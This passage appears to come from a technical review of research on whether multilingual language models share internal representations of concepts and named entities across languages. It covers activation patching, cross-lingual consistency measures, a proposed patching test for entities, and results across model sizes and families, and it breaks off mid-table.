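Vector similarity is the easiest internal measure to compute, but it is also the easiest to overinterpret. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) replaced only the subject's name in English statements such as "Paris is the capital of" with its equivalent in one of 52 other languages. They measured how similar the model's internal states were for the two versions and how much its top predictions agreed. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, similarity stayed fairly stable from layer to layer, while agreement fell steadily for languages unlike English. They conclude that similarity may be necessary for consistent answers but isn't sufficient.

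The comparison also included a baseline, a version of each statement with no name in it. For Arabic and Tamil names, similarity to the English version was about as low as when the name was missing. Without this baseline, a researcher could mistake similarity that comes from the rest of the sentence for a shared representation of the entity.

The logit lens works best at the end of a prompt, where the model is about to write the answer. At the end of a name, the model is predicting the next token, which may be a quotation mark or the word "is". The internal state there could therefore represent the United Kingdom without favouring any word for it.

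Unlike a probe, activation patching tests whether a state has the right effect. In the name-matching experiments by Gopal and colleagues, changing a state along the direction that a linear probe relied on barely changed the answer. But a successful patch shows only that the inserted state is enough to produce an answer, and the model may normally reach that answer in another way. A failed patch may mean only that the state didn't fit its new context.

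### Patching one translation into another

Dumas and colleagues developed the version of patching that most later work on shared concepts follows. They copy the model's internal states from a source prompt into a target prompt. Each prompt contains five solved translations followed by a word to translate.

| | Source prompt | Target prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | German into Italian | French into Chinese |
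| Word to translate | *Buch* (book) | *citron* (lemon) |
| Answer without patching | *libro* | 柠檬 |

The two prompts differ in input language, output language and concept, so the answer after patching shows which of these the state carried over from the source prompt.

#### Language first, then concept

In the first experiment, the researchers copied the state of the prompt's final token, the opening quotation mark after which the model writes its answer. They did this one layer at a time, inserting each state at the same layer of the target run. The table shows the most probable answer in Llama 2 7B, averaged over 200 pairs of prompts, with book and lemon as examples.

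| Layer | Answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (lemon, in Chinese) | Nothing |
| 12–16 | *limone* (lemon, in Italian) | The language |
| 17–31 | *libro* (book, in Italian) | The language and the concept |

Before layer 12, the final token's state contains nothing specific to the translation. Source prompts that paired random words in random languages confirmed this, because they also left the answer unchanged in those layers. From layer 12 the state determines the output language, and from about layer 16 it also determines the concept.

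The middle row shows that language can change while the concept stays the same. But this experiment never produced "book" in Chinese, because by the time the final token's state contained the concept, it also contained the instruction to write Italian. The result therefore fits both accounts introduced earlier, a concept independent of language and a separate mapping for each pair of languages.

#### Moving only the concept

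In the second experiment, the researchers copied the state from the last token of *Buch* and inserted it at the last token of *citron*. They did this at a chosen layer and every later one, because the prompt's final token collects information about the word over several layers. The rest of the target prompt still specified Chinese as the output language, and the model now wrote 书, Chinese for "book". This worked when the patch began anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15. Patches that began later had little effect, because the prompt's final token had already collected the information it used from *citron*.

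Both accounts predict this success too, since a model with separate mappings could have used its German–Chinese one on the state of *Buch*.

#### The average over languages

The third experiment separates the two accounts. Dumas and colleagues translated the same concept in five source prompts, with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and five different output languages. They averaged the states at the last token of each input word and inserted the average into the French–Chinese prompt:

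$$h_{\text{inserted}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i$$

Here *k* is 5 and each *h* is the state from one source prompt. If concept and language are separate, each state is roughly the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language, and the average is:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_{\text{book}} + z_{\text{language } i}\right) = z_{\text{book}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\text{language } i}$$

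Averaging keeps the concept part at full strength and blurs the language parts together. If the states are language-specific, they have no common part to preserve. The average would then mix five different codes and match none of the model's mappings, so the translation should get worse.

Averaging the model's internal states over prompts in different languages made the correct Chinese word more probable than using the state from a single German–Italian prompt. Averaging over five German–Italian prompts with different examples didn't raise the probability, which suggests that the improvement wasn't just due to averaging removing noise. The researchers think the different languages act like a majority vote, which helps when the model has misread the word in one of them.

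The experiment is strong evidence against language-specific representations, but it has two weaknesses. One of the five input words was Chinese, so the average came partly from the expected answer itself. Also, a neural network can sometimes combine several weak signals, so a mixture of language-specific states might not fail as completely as the argument requires.

#### Other models and a different task

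Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement from averaging in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. Some of these models computed language and concept in a less distinct order. In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, the stage at which the model wrote the original concept in the new language was weaker, which suggests that the two computations overlap more. All these models date from 2023 or 2024.

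The researchers also inserted averaged states into prompts that asked for a definition instead of a translation. The definitions Llama 2 7B wrote were about as close to those in a reference dictionary as the ones it wrote when given the word itself, or closer. This is relevant to whether representations are shared because the model used the same state for a second task. For a named entity, the equivalent task would be answering a factual question about it.

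### When the shared space appears

Körner and colleagues applied the averaging test to 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, the first taken after about 48 billion of its 4 trillion training tokens. They used 256 pairs of concepts, made from 398 nouns with human translations. To remove the overlap in the earlier experiment, they excluded English and both languages of the target prompt from the average. For translation from French into English, this left 42 ordered pairs of source languages. They counted an answer as correct only if the model wrote the whole word, whereas Dumas and colleagues had measured the probability of its first token.

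For most language pairs, the averaged state produced the right word at least as often as ordinary translation did, from the early checkpoints onwards. If the model had first learned separate representations and merged them later, the averaged state should have done badly at the early checkpoints.

Two comparisons help interpret this. The first used states from prompts in which the model copied an English word. These states worked best at first for English output, but for Chinese or Russian output, the average over other languages worked as well or better. English-specific representations therefore don't seem to have appeared long before shared ones. The second comparison used a state from the same language pair as the target prompt, which did no better than ordinary translation and sometimes did worse. Since that state should have worked equally well, some information about the original word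 probably survived elsewhere in the prompt.

The input language of the target prompt made little difference after patching, as one would expect if the patch bypasses the step that reads the word. But English gained most as an output language, followed by Chinese and then Russian, so a shared state doesn't help every language equally.

More limited tests with English output produced similar results for two larger models, OLMo-2 7B and Apertus 8B. In OLMo-2, whose training data is meant to be English, copied English words usually gave better states than the average over other languages.

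#### Rare words and apparent gains

The averaged states worked less well for rare concepts. The model translated the most frequent words correctly from early on, but almost never produced some of the rare ones after patching. For the rarest French and Spanish words, the model made more errors with patching than without it. Körner and colleagues attribute this partly to poor alignment of rare concepts across languages. The frequency estimates came from English text rather than EuroLLM's training data, so they are approximate.

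Native speakers also examined the wrong answers and found more of them partly right (such as "dress" for "skirt" or "arrow" for "archer") than completely wrong. An averaged state can evidently contain some of a concept's meaning without being precise enough to select the right word. For named entities, the equivalent would be a state that represents a European country but not France specifically.

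The same analysis showed that some apparent improvements were changes in behaviour rather than in the ability to translate. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model translated it as "avocado", but wrote the expected "attorney" after patching. Words for "lawyer" in other languages don't also mean "avocado", so averaging removes the ambiguity. The model's translation of Spanish *mañana* changed from "morning" to "tomorrow", both of which are correct.

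Patching also made the model less likely to copy words unchanged. With an averaged state patched in, it translated French *tour* as "tower" instead of copying it, though it may already have been able to translate the word.

Averaging the model's internal states for the country Georgia over languages that call it something like Грузия would distinguish it from the US state. A patched model might also stop copying *Londres* into English and write "London". Either change would raise accuracy without showing that the model had learned more about the entity, so a tester should analyse ambiguous names and copied answers separately.

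### Separate routes for tokens and meanings

The way Feucht and colleagues found the separate attention heads for copying tokens and copying meanings matters here because it used names.

The researchers took 1,024 names from CounterFact, a dataset of facts about entities such as the bassist Paul Chambers. They placed each name after a sequence of random tokens, then repeated the sequence so that the model would expect the name again. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time into a run where the name hadn't appeared. A head that raises the probability of the name's first token may just be copying the next token. To find heads that carry a whole name, they measured the probability of its second token, which the model would write one step later. They found the token-copying heads by a similar method, using random tokens and the probability of the first one.

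Token-copying heads attend to the token they are about to copy, while the heads that copy meaning attend to the end of the word or name. This suggests that a model gathers information about a multi-token name at its last token, which is useful when choosing a state to patch.

To test whether the meaning heads work across languages, Feucht and colleagues copied the heads' outputs from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one. When they copied the outputs of about 80 heads, Llama 2 7B wrote the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. When they copied the outputs of a different set of heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model kept the German word's meaning but wrote it in English.

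Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, found a similar division when models translated whole sentences. Across three model families and 20 translation directions, one small set of attention heads controlled the output language and another preserved the meaning. Changing about 1% of the relevant heads made a model translate about as well without instructions as with them.

Disabling the meaning heads had a weaker effect on the translation of single-token words, so token-copying heads may help with those. The results for Pythia-6.9B were also less clear than for the other three models. The researchers used English names to find the meaning heads, but tested them across languages only with ordinary words.

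### From common nouns to names

The main gap in this evidence is that all the experiments with averaged concepts used common nouns, mostly short ones. Dumas and colleagues drew theirs from a list of 200 things that are easy to picture. Körner and colleagues included more abstract words, but no names.

Names could behave differently from common nouns for several reasons. Many names are rare, and rare nouns gave the weakest results. Names also often take more tokens. They may have many close neighbours as well. A state that stands only for "country in Europe" would be similar for France and Italy but would give the wrong capital. Common nouns have near neighbours too, but a definition of "dress" is partly correct for "skirt", whereas Rome is wrong as the capital of France.

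Some studies come close to filling the gap. Fierro and colleagues, for example, used questions about named entities, but they patched the state at the question's final token and left the states at the name unchanged. Their experiment therefore doesn't test whether the state for Spanish *Alemania* can replace the state for "Germany".

Ai and colleagues changed only the name's language in an English statement, then copied activity from the all-English version into selected layers as the model processed the mixed-language one. This made predictions more consistent in the small Llama model but not in the 8-billion-parameter one, while two other types of model showed the reverse pattern. Their patch covered every token, so it doesn't isolate the name. Gopal and colleagues isolated the name in their patches between scripts, but their model had to judge whether two names matched.

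No published study appears to have averaged a model's internal states for a named entity over several languages and then tested whether the model can use the average to recall facts. Two English-only studies from 2026 help show how to do it.

#### Which tokens and layers to patch

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two places to insert a different entity into prompts such as "The capital of France is". In early and middle layers, replacing the state at the entity's token changed the answer in 90–100% of cases, while replacing the state at the final token changed it in only about 2.4%. In late layers this reversed, to 2–4% at the entity's token and 88–97% at the final token. The switch came at around layer 20 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 32 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B. Replacing the state at the entity's token therefore has to happen before the switch, at layers that depend on the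 model.

Names with several tokens raise a further problem. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, replaced one name with another in an English question, recorded how the hidden states changed, and added that change to the hidden states for a different question about the original entity. Copying the change at each token of the name to the corresponding token worked better than using the best single vector on five of six models. Every replacement name had the same number of tokens as the original.

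This is harder across languages. "United Kingdom" and イギリス may have different numbers of tokens, and *Reino Unido* reverses the English word order. Copying states token by token would put the state of *Reino* (kingdom) where the state of "United" belongs. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) avoided a similar difficulty by using multiple-choice questions and patching only the last two tokens of the prompt, which correspond in every language. However, the state at those tokens contains the whole task as well as the entity.

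The simplest solution is to take the state from the last token of each name and insert it into a question about an entity with a one-token name, such as "Italy" if the tokeniser keeps it whole. The patch then replaces the entire name. If the name in the question had several tokens, the model could still use the unpatched ones. Copying states token by token is still a useful check on names that match in length and word order.

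#### A test for named entities

The test below asks whether the state a model forms from フランス and its equivalents in other languages can answer English questions about France.

1. Choose entities about which the model answers at least two English questions correctly, such as a country's capital and official language. Include names that it translates correctly and names that it doesn't, matched by type, frequency and token count.
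2. Put each name in a translation prompt in several languages other than English, and cut the prompt off after the name. Record the state at the name's last token, and average these states over the languages.
3. Use English names outside the test set to find layers where patching from one English prompt to another works. Keep these layers for the main test.
4. Insert the averaged state for France at "Italy" in "The capital of Italy is" and "The official language of Italy is".
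5. Score the whole answer and accept recognised aliases.

Cutting off the translation prompt keeps the answer and the relation out of the inserted state. A question is a poor source for that state because the relation may come before the name. In "The capital of France is", for example, the state at "France" may already contain information about capitals.

Factual questions have an advantage over translation prompts because a state that contains only the sounds of *furansu* might help a model write "France" but not "Paris". The tester should still run the patch in a translation prompt to see whether a name can fail in one task and succeed in the other. English questions are a good starting point because models rarely have trouble writing the answer. Results from Japanese questions would also depend on the conversion step.

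#### Controls

Patching in a state for France from another English prompt shows how well the patch can work when both prompts are in English. A state for a different country, such as Spain, shows whether the effect depends on the entity. Random vectors of the same length test for general disruption, and reinserting a run's own state should change nothing. Agarwal found that random vectors almost never produced a meaningful switch, but that in the last layers even states from unrelated prompts could make the model output the answer to the unrelated prompt.

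The first two controls make it possible to express the result on a common scale:

$$\text{Sharing score} = \frac{p_{\text{other languages}} - p_{\text{wrong entity}}}{p_{\text{English}} - p_{\text{wrong entity}}}$$

Each *p* is the proportion of cases in which the model gives the tested entity's answer. Suppose the model names the tested country's capital, such as "Paris" for France, in 80% of cases with English states, 62% with averaged states from other languages, and 5% with states from the wrong country. The score is (62 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 0.76. If English states produce that answer in only 10% of cases, the patch doesn't work well enough to test whether the languages share representations.

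The tester should try each language separately, and average over several prompts in one language, as Dumas and colleagues did, to see whether any gain from averaging comes from combining languages. Repeating the test without names that are spelled like the English one also helps, because if "France" in French is among the averaged states, the model may be recognising an English word.

Prompt format can matter just as much. For Gemma-2-2B, the transferred changes studied by Chen and colleagues removed 22% of the prediction error when the prompts lacked the marker that normally opens the model's input, and 58–68% in later experiments that included it.

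#### Why two questions are necessary

Inserting France's state could make every word associated with France more probable, whatever the question. Chen and colleagues developed a way to detect this. In the capital question, let $\delta_1$ be the change in the log probability of "Paris" minus the change in that of "French". In the language question, let $\delta_2$ be the change for "French" minus the change for "Paris". Then:

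$$\text{Specific effect} = \frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{2} \qquad \text{General effect} = \frac{\delta_1 - \delta_2}{2}$$

If the patch favours "Paris" by 2 in the first question and "French" by 2 in the second, the specific effect is 2 and the general effect is 0. If it favours "French" by 2 in both, $\delta_1$ is −2 and $\delta_2$ is 2. The specific effect is then 0 and the general effect is −2, so the patch promotes "French" regardless of the question.

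In small models, a tester who asks only one question about each entity could mistake a general association for factual recall. In Llama-3.2-1B, the transferred change reduced the overall error by 49% compared with predicting no change, but increased the error in the specific effect by 11.4%. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters passed a test of the specific effect on one new set of entities.

#### What would count for and against sharing

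| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Averaged states give the right answers to both questions nearly as often as English states, and wrong-entity states don't | The names share a representation that the model uses to recall facts |
| States from single languages work, but their average fails | The representations are language-specific |
| The patch works in translation prompts but not in factual questions | The model links the names without using that link for facts |
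| The model often names the capital of another country in the same region | The states share the type of entity but not its identity |
| Only names spelled like the English one work | The model relies on spelling |
| English states fail too | The patch is unsuitable, so the test is uninformative |

Success with a representation averaged across languages would be stronger evidence than success with one language, for the same reason as with common nouns. Failure would be harder to interpret if single languages also gave mixed results, because a few poorly represented names could spoil the average. Leaving out one language at a time would show whether they did.

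To check the translation score, the tester compares patching results for names the model translated correctly with those for matched names it didn't. Suppose the patch succeeds for 80 of 100 correctly translated names and 30 of 100 others. Translation would then be a useful but imperfect sign of a shared representation. The 20 failures among the correctly translated names might be memorised pairs, while the 30 successes among the others would be entities the model could recognise in other languages but couldn't name on request. If the patch succeeded equally often in both groups, the translation score wouldn't help identify which of these entities had a shared representation.

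## Does translation accuracy predict factual consistency across model sizes and families?

If translation scores reflect shared representations, and models use those representations to recall facts, a model should be most consistent between the languages where it translates names best. Testing this requires a measure of consistency, and existing measures differ in how they treat wrong answers.

### Measures of consistency

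Liu and colleagues use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of facts a model recalls in both languages by the number it recalls in at least one:

$$J(a, b) = \frac{\text{facts recalled in both } a \text{ and } b}{\text{facts recalled in } a \text{, in } b \text{ or in both}}$$

Facts that the model recalls in neither language have no effect, even if it gives the same wrong answer in both.

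Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, introduced RankC, which does count shared mistakes. It compares how the model ranks a fixed list of possible answers in each language. For question *i*, let *P@j* be the share of the model's top *j* answers in one language that are also among its top *j* in the other. With *Q* questions and *N* possible answers to each, the formula is:

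$$\text{RankC}(a, b) = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \, P_i@j \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{N-k}}$$

Each weight is about 2.7 times the next, so with ten possible answers the comparison of first choices carries 63% of the total.

In the example below, each question has three possible answers, and A is always correct.

| Question | Ranking in English | Ranking in Japanese | Correct in | RankC |
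|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, C, B | Both | 0.88 |
| 2 | B, A, C | B, A, C | Neither | 1.00 |
| 3 | A, B, C | B, A, C | English only | 0.33 |

For the first question, the model's top choice is the same in both languages, its top two choices have one answer in common, and its top three contain the same answers. Weighting these overlaps of 1, 0.5 and 1 by 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gives a score of 0.88. RankC averaged over all the questions is 0.74. The Jaccard index is only 0.5, because the model recalls two facts in at least one language but only one of them in both.

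Qi and colleagues found that BLOOM-3b gave the same wrong answer to one question in English, Spanish and Vietnamese, but not in Hungarian or Greek. They took this as a sign that the first three languages share knowledge inside the model. But a model that names English as the official language whenever it is unsure would also make the same mistakes in every language. Ai and colleagues used RankC in their name-replacement experiment, where a high score also doesn't show that the model gets the facts right.

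Unlike a symmetric measure such as the Jaccard index, a directional measure shows in which language a model fails to recall facts that it recalls in the other. Suppose a model recalls 80 of 100 facts in English, 40 in Korean and 38 in both. The Jaccard index is 38/82, or 0.46. The model recalls in Korean only 48% of the facts it recalls in English, but it recalls in English 95% of the facts it recalls in Korean.

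#### Why the Jaccard index rises with accuracy

Suppose a model learned every fact separately in each language, so that recalling a fact in one language made it no more likely to recall it in the other. If it recalls a proportion *p* of the facts in each, the expected index is roughly:

$$J = \frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

| Recall in each language | Jaccard index with no link between languages |
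|---|---|
| 20% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.90 |

Unequal accuracy also limits the index. If the model recalls 80% of facts in one language and 20% in the other, the index can't exceed 0.25, even if the model recalls all of the 20% in the first language too.

In Liu and colleagues' results, average recall and the average Jaccard index have a correlation of 0.995 across 12 models, so ranking the models by consistency is almost the same as ranking them by accuracy.

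One correction compares the share of facts recalled in both languages, *c*, with the share expected by chance:

$$\text{Agreement beyond chance} = \frac{c - p^2}{p - p^2}$$

This value is 0 if recall in the two languages is unrelated and 1 if the model recalls the same facts in both. A value above 0 doesn't prove that the languages share anything, because some facts are common in the training text of every language.

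Qi and colleagues designed RankC to be independent of accuracy, and it nearly was in their tests of four BLOOM models. Average accuracy rose from 21.1% in the smallest model to 26.0% in the largest, which has about five times as many parameters, while RankC changed by only two points. But the two can't be fully independent, since a model that answers correctly in both languages must have the same first choice in both. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three newer models on facts from the BMLAMA dataset. Accuracy and RankC were 31.4% and 35.2% for Gemma 3 4B, 36.9% and 39.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 39.5% and 41.9% for Aya Expanse 8B.

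#### When a habit looks like consistency

True-or-false questions create another problem, because a model that always answers "false" is correct about every false statement in every language and so gets a perfect Jaccard index on those statements. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this bias in Qwen3-14B. In Korean, the model rejected 75% to 79% of false statements, depending on how they were made, but accepted only 21.6% of true ones. The researchers attribute its apparent consistency on false statements to this bias.

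Llama 3.1 8B had the opposite bias and accepted too many false statements, especially in Korean. It accepted 88.4% of true statements in Korean and 85.4% in German. When the researchers replaced the subject with a plausible alternative, it rejected only 29.4% of the resulting statements in Korean, compared with 55.6% in German. The results on true statements alone would therefore suggest that its factual knowledge was equally good in both languages. Asking the model to write the answer avoids this bias, although the model can still favour common answers.

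### Correlations across language pairs

For each model, Liu and colleagues calculated the correlation between translation scores and the Jaccard index across all 136 language pairs. The correlation was above 0.7 for subject and joint scores, and above 0.5 for object scores. A correlation of 0.7 accounts for 49% of the variation in consistency, and one of 0.5 for 25%. The correlations were generally weaker in the OLMo models, especially for object scores. Liu and colleagues think this is because OLMo's training data contained few facts in languages other than English and because the prompts contained no English.

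High consistency with a low translation score was rare. Low consistency with a high translation score was more common, for example in the object scores of the smallest Llama model. Liu and colleagues conclude that translating entities may be necessary for consistent recall but isn't sufficient.

They attribute the stronger correlation for subjects to the subject's role in the question, since a model that can't identify the subject is unlikely to find the fact. The choice of facts in KLAR may also contribute, because its object scores depend heavily on a few language names.

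The shared answer key should strengthen the correlation for objects, but that correlation was weaker than the one for subjects. Shared answer strings therefore probably don't explain most of the relationship. They could still have affected both correlations somewhat, because many of KLAR's capitals and countries are subjects in some facts and objects in others.

#### Does the object score set a limit?

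Consistency was almost always lower than the object score, with OLMo 1B the exception. Liu and colleagues describe the object score as an upper bound on consistency, since a model has to write the object correctly in both tasks.

There is no mathematical reason for such a bound. Suppose a model recalls the same 40 of 100 facts in both languages and can translate only the objects of those 40. Its Jaccard index is 1, but its object score is 0.4. The scores differ because the translation score divides by all 100 facts, while the Jaccard index divides by only the 40 that the model recalls in at least one language.

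The pattern could simply mean that translating an object is easier than recalling a fact about it. A stronger test of the limit would check whether the model ever recalls a particular object in a language it can't translate that object into.

#### 136 pairs from 17 languages

Liu and colleagues report that all the correlations are significant at *p* < 0.001. A standard significance test assumes that the 136 observations are independent, but each language appears in 16 pairs. If a model handles Hebrew badly, both scores fall in all 16 pairs that include Hebrew.

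The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.7 would run from 0.60 to 0.78 with 136 independent observations, and from 0.33 to 0.88 with 17. A correlation of 0.5 would have a *p*-value of less than 0.001 with 136 observations, but about 0.04 with 17. The effective number of observations probably lies between 17 and 136, so the relationship is likely to be real, but its strength is less certain than the reported significance suggests.

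A permutation test can account for the shared languages. The researcher arranges the consistency scores in a 17-by-17 grid, shuffles the order of the languages and recalculates the correlation with the unshuffled translation scores. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often a correlation as high as the real one arises by chance.

Even a reliable correlation could reflect how much training text each language has, or spelling, name frequency and fragmentation, which Liu and colleagues didn't control for. Spelling is a plausible cause because the most consistent pairs in Qi and colleagues' 2023 study were mostly languages written in the Latin alphabet, along with Russian and Ukrainian.

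To allow for general differences between languages, a researcher could give each language its own constant in a regression:

$$J(a, b) = \lambda_a + \lambda_b + \beta\,T(a, b) + \text{error}$$

*T* is the translation score, and each λ represents how well the model generally handles a language. A positive β would mean that language pairs with better translation than their two languages would predict also have higher consistency than predicted.

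But this could remove the effect of interest. In the three-stage account, each language connects separately to a common space, so the quality of translation between Japanese and Hebrew depends mainly on how well each connects to that space. The constants would absorb most of that variation, and β could be close to zero even if shared representations produced all the consistency. Averages over language pairs therefore can't distinguish general ability in a language from successful links between particular names.

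### The same results for individual facts

Liu and colleagues also counted individual cases, each being one fact in one language pair, for a total of 356,184 per model. A case is "consistent" if the model recalls the fact in both languages and "aligned" if at least one of its four translations succeeds.

The table gives their results. The final column, calculated from their counts, shows the largest possible share of inconsistent cases in which all four translations failed.

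| Model | Average recall | Average Jaccard index | Consistent cases | Aligned cases | Inconsistent cases with no correct translation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 35% | 94% | 9% |
| Gemma 4B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 54% | 99% | 2% |
| Gemma 12B | 0.73 | 0.78 | 64% | over 99% | 1% |
| Llama 1B | 0.53 | 0.54 | 38% | 94% | 10% |
| Llama 3B | 0.65 | 0.68 | 53% | 98% | 4% |
| Llama 8B | 0.71 | 0.74 | 60% | 99% | 1% |
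| Qwen 1.7B | 0.48 | 0.49 | 32% | 91% | 14% |
| Qwen 4B | 0.59 | 0.60 | 45% | 97% | 6% |
| Qwen 8B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 52% | 98% | 4% |
| OLMo 1B | 0.27 | 0.27 | 12% | 59% | 46% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.38 | 0.35 | 20% | 82% | 23% |
| OLMo 13B | 0.43 | 0.39 | 24% | 88% | 15% |

The share of consistent cases is lower than the Jaccard index because it also counts facts that the model recalls in neither language.

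#### A label that fits nearly every case

Liu and colleagues point out that over 99% of consistent cases in highly multilingual models such as Gemma and Qwen are aligned. For Gemma 12B, this is expected because over 99% of all its cases are aligned, including about 99% of the inconsistent ones. Alignment therefore barely distinguishes this model's consistent cases from its inconsistent ones.

By this definition, failed translation can account for only a small part of most models' inconsistency. Gemma 12B had 127,000 inconsistent cases, and all four translations failed in only about 1,000 of them. Even for Qwen 1.7B, failed translation accounts for at most 14% of the inconsistency. OLMo 1B is the only model for which it could be close to half. A stricter definition, such as requiring the model to translate both names correctly in both directions, would count more cases as translation failures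 and might separate the two groups better.

The "inconsistent" group also combines cases where the model recalled the fact in only one language with cases where it recalled it in neither. Average recall and the share of consistent cases are enough to estimate the number of each. Facts recalled in neither language made up about half of the inconsistent cases for Gemma 12B and about two-thirds for OLMo 1B. The models may never have learned many of these facts, and successful translation couldn't have corrected that.

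#### Fewer than 10%, compared with what?

When all four translations failed, fewer than 10% of cases were consistent, whatever the model's family or size. This is the main evidence that translation is necessary for consistency. Liu and colleagues conclude that alignment is a prerequisite or bottleneck for consistency.

For OLMo 1B, however, only 12% of all cases were consistent. The rate among aligned cases was about 13% if the rate among non-aligned cases was just under 10%, and about 20% if no non-aligned case was consistent. The difference could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 20 percentage points, and at the lower end translation accuracy would barely help predict which facts this model recalls consistently.

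The contrast is much clearer in the other models. Gemma 1B was consistent in about 36% of aligned cases and fewer than 10% of non-aligned ones, and Gemma 12B in about 64% and fewer than 10%. A complete failure to translate therefore strongly predicts inconsistency in these models, but it occurred in only 6% of Gemma 1B's cases and about 0.3% of Gemma 12B's. Some of these failures may come from faulty names in the answer key, which would also make the model fail the factual question.

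### Comparing sizes and families

Translation accuracy predicts which models are more consistent. Ranking the 12 models by their share of aligned cases gives the same order as ranking them by share of consistent cases, apart from two ties. At similar sizes, Gemma and Llama come first, then Qwen, then OLMo.

Ranking the models by average recall also gives the same order, apart from one tie, so the comparison provides no evidence that translation measures anything beyond a model's general ability with facts in many languages. Twelve models from four families are too few to separate these explanations, particularly as models in the same family have similar training data.

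Changes within families are less uniform. From the smallest to the largest Gemma model, the share of consistent cases rose by 29 percentage points and the share of aligned cases by only 6. In OLMo, the share of consistent cases rose by 12 points and the share of aligned cases by 29. Most Gemma cases were already aligned at 1 billion parameters, so the gain in consistency must have come mainly from something the aligned label doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at representing relations and retrieving facts. Gemma may also have become better at translating in all four directions, which the label wouldn't show.

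Higher recall accounts for only part of the improvement in consistency. Based on the table's averages, agreement beyond chance rises from about 0.35 to 0.56 in Gemma, from 0.38 to 0.48 in Llama and from 0.35 to 0.44 in Qwen, but stays between 0.23 and 0.24 in OLMo. Larger multilingual models thus seem to recall more of the same facts in different languages, while larger OLMo models recall more facts without much more overlap than expected by chance. The OLMo figures may be low partly because its recall differs so much between English and other languages, which limits the possible overlap.

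### Alignment and accuracy on individual questions

*Can you map it to English?* tests how alignment relates to performance on individual questions within one language, so overall differences between languages can't explain the results. It measures alignment from hidden states instead of translations, and uses reading comprehension, story endings and commonsense reasoning instead of factual recall.

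The study took the questions that a model answered correctly in English and split them by whether the model also answered correctly in the other language. It then compared the model's hidden states for the English and non-English texts. One measure counts a question as aligned if the hidden states for matching combinations of text and answer are more similar across the two languages than those for mismatched combinations. For example, the states for "I am a cat. Meow!" should be closer to those for its French translation than to those for the French translation of "I am a cat. Woof!"

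The study made 33 comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, using three measures of alignment for each of 11 combinations of language and task. Alignment was higher for the successful questions in 30 of the comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight. The comparisons aren't independent, because the three measures use the same questions.

Patching provided stronger evidence. The model answered 148 reading questions correctly in English but not in Italian. Copying the English state at layer 14 into the Italian run corrected 68.9% of them. The control used the state from an unrelated English question with the same answer letter, which could push the model towards that letter without carrying the right meaning. For 41.2% of the 148 questions, only the matching English state corrected the answer.

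These results make it more plausible that alignment affects individual answers, but they don't show that translating a name predicts whether the model will recall a fact about it. The reading test supplies the relevant information in a passage, and a patch near the end of the prompt transfers much more than the representation of one name.

### Larger and newer models

No published study appears to have tested whether entity translation accuracy predicts factual consistency in models larger than 13 billion parameters or in current commercial models. There is better evidence on whether such models are still inconsistent.

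*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) tested GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, on 383 difficult questions in 12 languages. The model answered 9 questions correctly in every language, 202 in only some and 172 in none. Of the 211 questions it answered correctly in at least one language, it failed 96% in at least one other.

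That figure partly reflects the number of languages and the difficulty of the questions. A model with a 95% chance of answering correctly in each language, independently of the others, would get a question right in all 12 only 54% of the time, so a result for 12 languages isn't comparable with the Jaccard index for two.

In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) asked eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters to judge 1,500 claims in eight languages. On average, when a model judged a claim correctly in English, it misjudged the same claim in another language 15.7% of the time. The models' AUROC for separating true from false claims was 0.046 higher in English than in the other languages. The gap was much larger for the two smallest models, at 0.116 and 0.130.

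Higher accuracy doesn't always narrow the gap between languages. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, gave 30 open models the same 3,300 quiz questions in six European languages. Llama 3.1 8B scored between 44% and 52%, depending on the language, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored between 58% and 66%. Both models had an eight-point gap between their best and worst languages.

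#### Commercial models

In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and a range of open models on multiple-choice questions from exams and other local sources in 91 languages. They used GPT-5.5 to translate each question into English.

All four commercial models scored 4.3 to 9.7 percentage points higher in the original language than in English on questions about particular regions. When a commercial model answered a regional question correctly in only one of the two languages, that language was the original 61% to 73% of the time. Errors in the machine translations may explain some of this. Even so, consistency with English isn't always a good target, because a model may know more about a place in the local language.

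Using questions that don't depend on a region, the researchers also tested whether the gap between English and the original language narrows as open models get larger. They found no reliable evidence that it does. Yet their accuracy figures do show a smaller gap for the largest model in several families:

| Family | Smaller model | Gap | Larger model | Gap |
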